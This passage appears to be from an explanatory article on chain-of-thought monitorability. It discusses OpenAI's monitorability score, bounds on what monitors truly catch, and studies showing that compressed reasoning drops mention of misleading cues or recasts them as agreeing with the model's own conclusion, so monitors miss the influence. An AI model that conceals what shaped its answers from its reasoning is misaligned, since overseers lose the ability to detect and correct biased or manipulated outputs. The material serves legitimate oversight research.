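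Another weakness is that the score penalises reasoning for leaving out an influence but not for claiming one that wasn't there, so a model that described every fact as important would get a perfect score. The team didn't check for false claims because the method can show that a fact influenced some answers but not that it had no influence on a given answer.

These doubts are more about how serious the omissions are than whether they occurred. The reasoning used the two thyroid facts so rarely that the score would stay close to zero even with a moderate error in $R$, for example if sex had influenced only 10% of the correct answers instead of 19%.

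### OpenAI's measure

The Level 0 score comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the source of the tests OpenAI later ran on GPT-6 Astra. The paper defines monitorability by what a monitor can predict, so the result depends on the monitor as well as the text. OpenAI calls monitorability in this sense a core pillar of its safety cases, which are a developer's arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

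Guan and colleagues' tests cover a model's steps, its output and the influences on it, but the thyroid experiment covers only influences. A biased diagnosis looks the same as an unbiased one, whereas cheating often leaves evidence in the output.

For tests of influence, their full measure also penalises false alarms. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, write it as

$$g = M_0 \times \sqrt{N_1 \times N_0},$$

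where $N_1$ is the share of responses the monitor correctly clears when the cue was present but the model didn't give the target answer, and $N_0$ is the share it clears when there was no cue. If $M_0$ is 0.8 and the monitor clears 90% and 98% of those responses, the score is 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 0.75.

Guan and colleagues concluded that frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable, with average scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Such averages can hide large differences between tasks. Duzan and Stickland used the same measure on remarks made in passing. Models scored 0.81 when choosing a software library, 0.49 when rating things like essays and job candidates, and 0.16 when making everyday choices.

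High scores also deserve less trust than low ones. Fu and colleagues point out that a model might have given some of the target answers without the cue, and that a monitor's successes could all come from those. They proved that the share of truly caused answers that the monitor catches, $r$, lies between two limits:

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{\pi + R - 1}{R}\right) \leq r \leq \min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi}{R}\right).$$

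The share of caused answers that the monitor catches is at most $M_0$. In the earlier example, where $R$ is 0.25 and $\pi$ is 0.02, that share is between 0 and 8%, which is a failure even at the upper limit. If $\pi$ were 0.5, $M_0$ would be 1, but the true share could be anything from 0 to 100%. Even if $\pi$ were 0.9, the monitor might catch only 60%.

The difference can change a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to describe how cues affected its answers. After training, its score on one set of logic questions rose by 12 points when they used the upper limit and fell by 6 when they used the lower one. Guan and colleagues independently derived equivalent limits in October 2026.

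A monitor's good score may also have little to do with the reasoning. In Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, a monitor correctly identified the answers that a hint from an authority had changed, but so did a simple rule based only on the final answer. In another experiment, three models judged analyses of security flaws in code. They were given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but they graded only 42% of the analyses correctly, less than the 53% they would have scored by calling every analysis correct. Those models had the information and couldn't use it, whereas a better monitor would not have helped in the thyroid experiment because the information wasn't in the text.

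### Whether longer reasoning reveals more

Guan and colleagues also found that longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor. This fits the results for Astra, whose shorter reasoning accounted for most of its loss of monitorability. But later experiments suggest that length matters less than what the model leaves out when it shortens its reasoning.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small models to reason briefly, using three methods. They measured whether a monitor could tell when a user's opinions had influenced an answer. Although some of the reasoning was 70% shorter, no model's score on this measure fell by more than 0.08. A model can mention an influence in one sentence, and the shortest reasoning still tended to begin by summarising the user's views.

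The team added a misleading sentence to medical questions, such as a claim that most of the reader's colleagues favour a certain wrong answer. Most of the trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but the three under the tightest length limit all fell by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The loss depended on how much the reasoning had been shortened, not on its final length. One heavily compressed model scored 0.49 even though it wrote more than another that had lost little and scored 0.83.

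Some of the shortened reasoning no longer mentioned the misleading sentence. In other cases, it presented the colleagues' view as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on medical grounds. A monitor searching for the cue would find it in those cases but would see no sign that it had influenced the conclusion.

By contrast, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that when developers allowed longer responses during training, models became slightly better at maths and coding but harder to monitor. Monitorability was also lower on harder logic puzzles and science questions. A possible reason is that a model that can't solve a problem may rely on a hint without explaining how it reached its answer.

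This complicates the idea that hard tasks make monitoring safer by forcing models to think in the text. A task can be hard enough to need reasoning and still too hard for the model to solve by reasoning alone, so other influences can affect its answer. Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help either. In the case of the 61-year-old man, Qwen3-8B wrote about a thousand words, many of them on repeated attempts to remember a formula.
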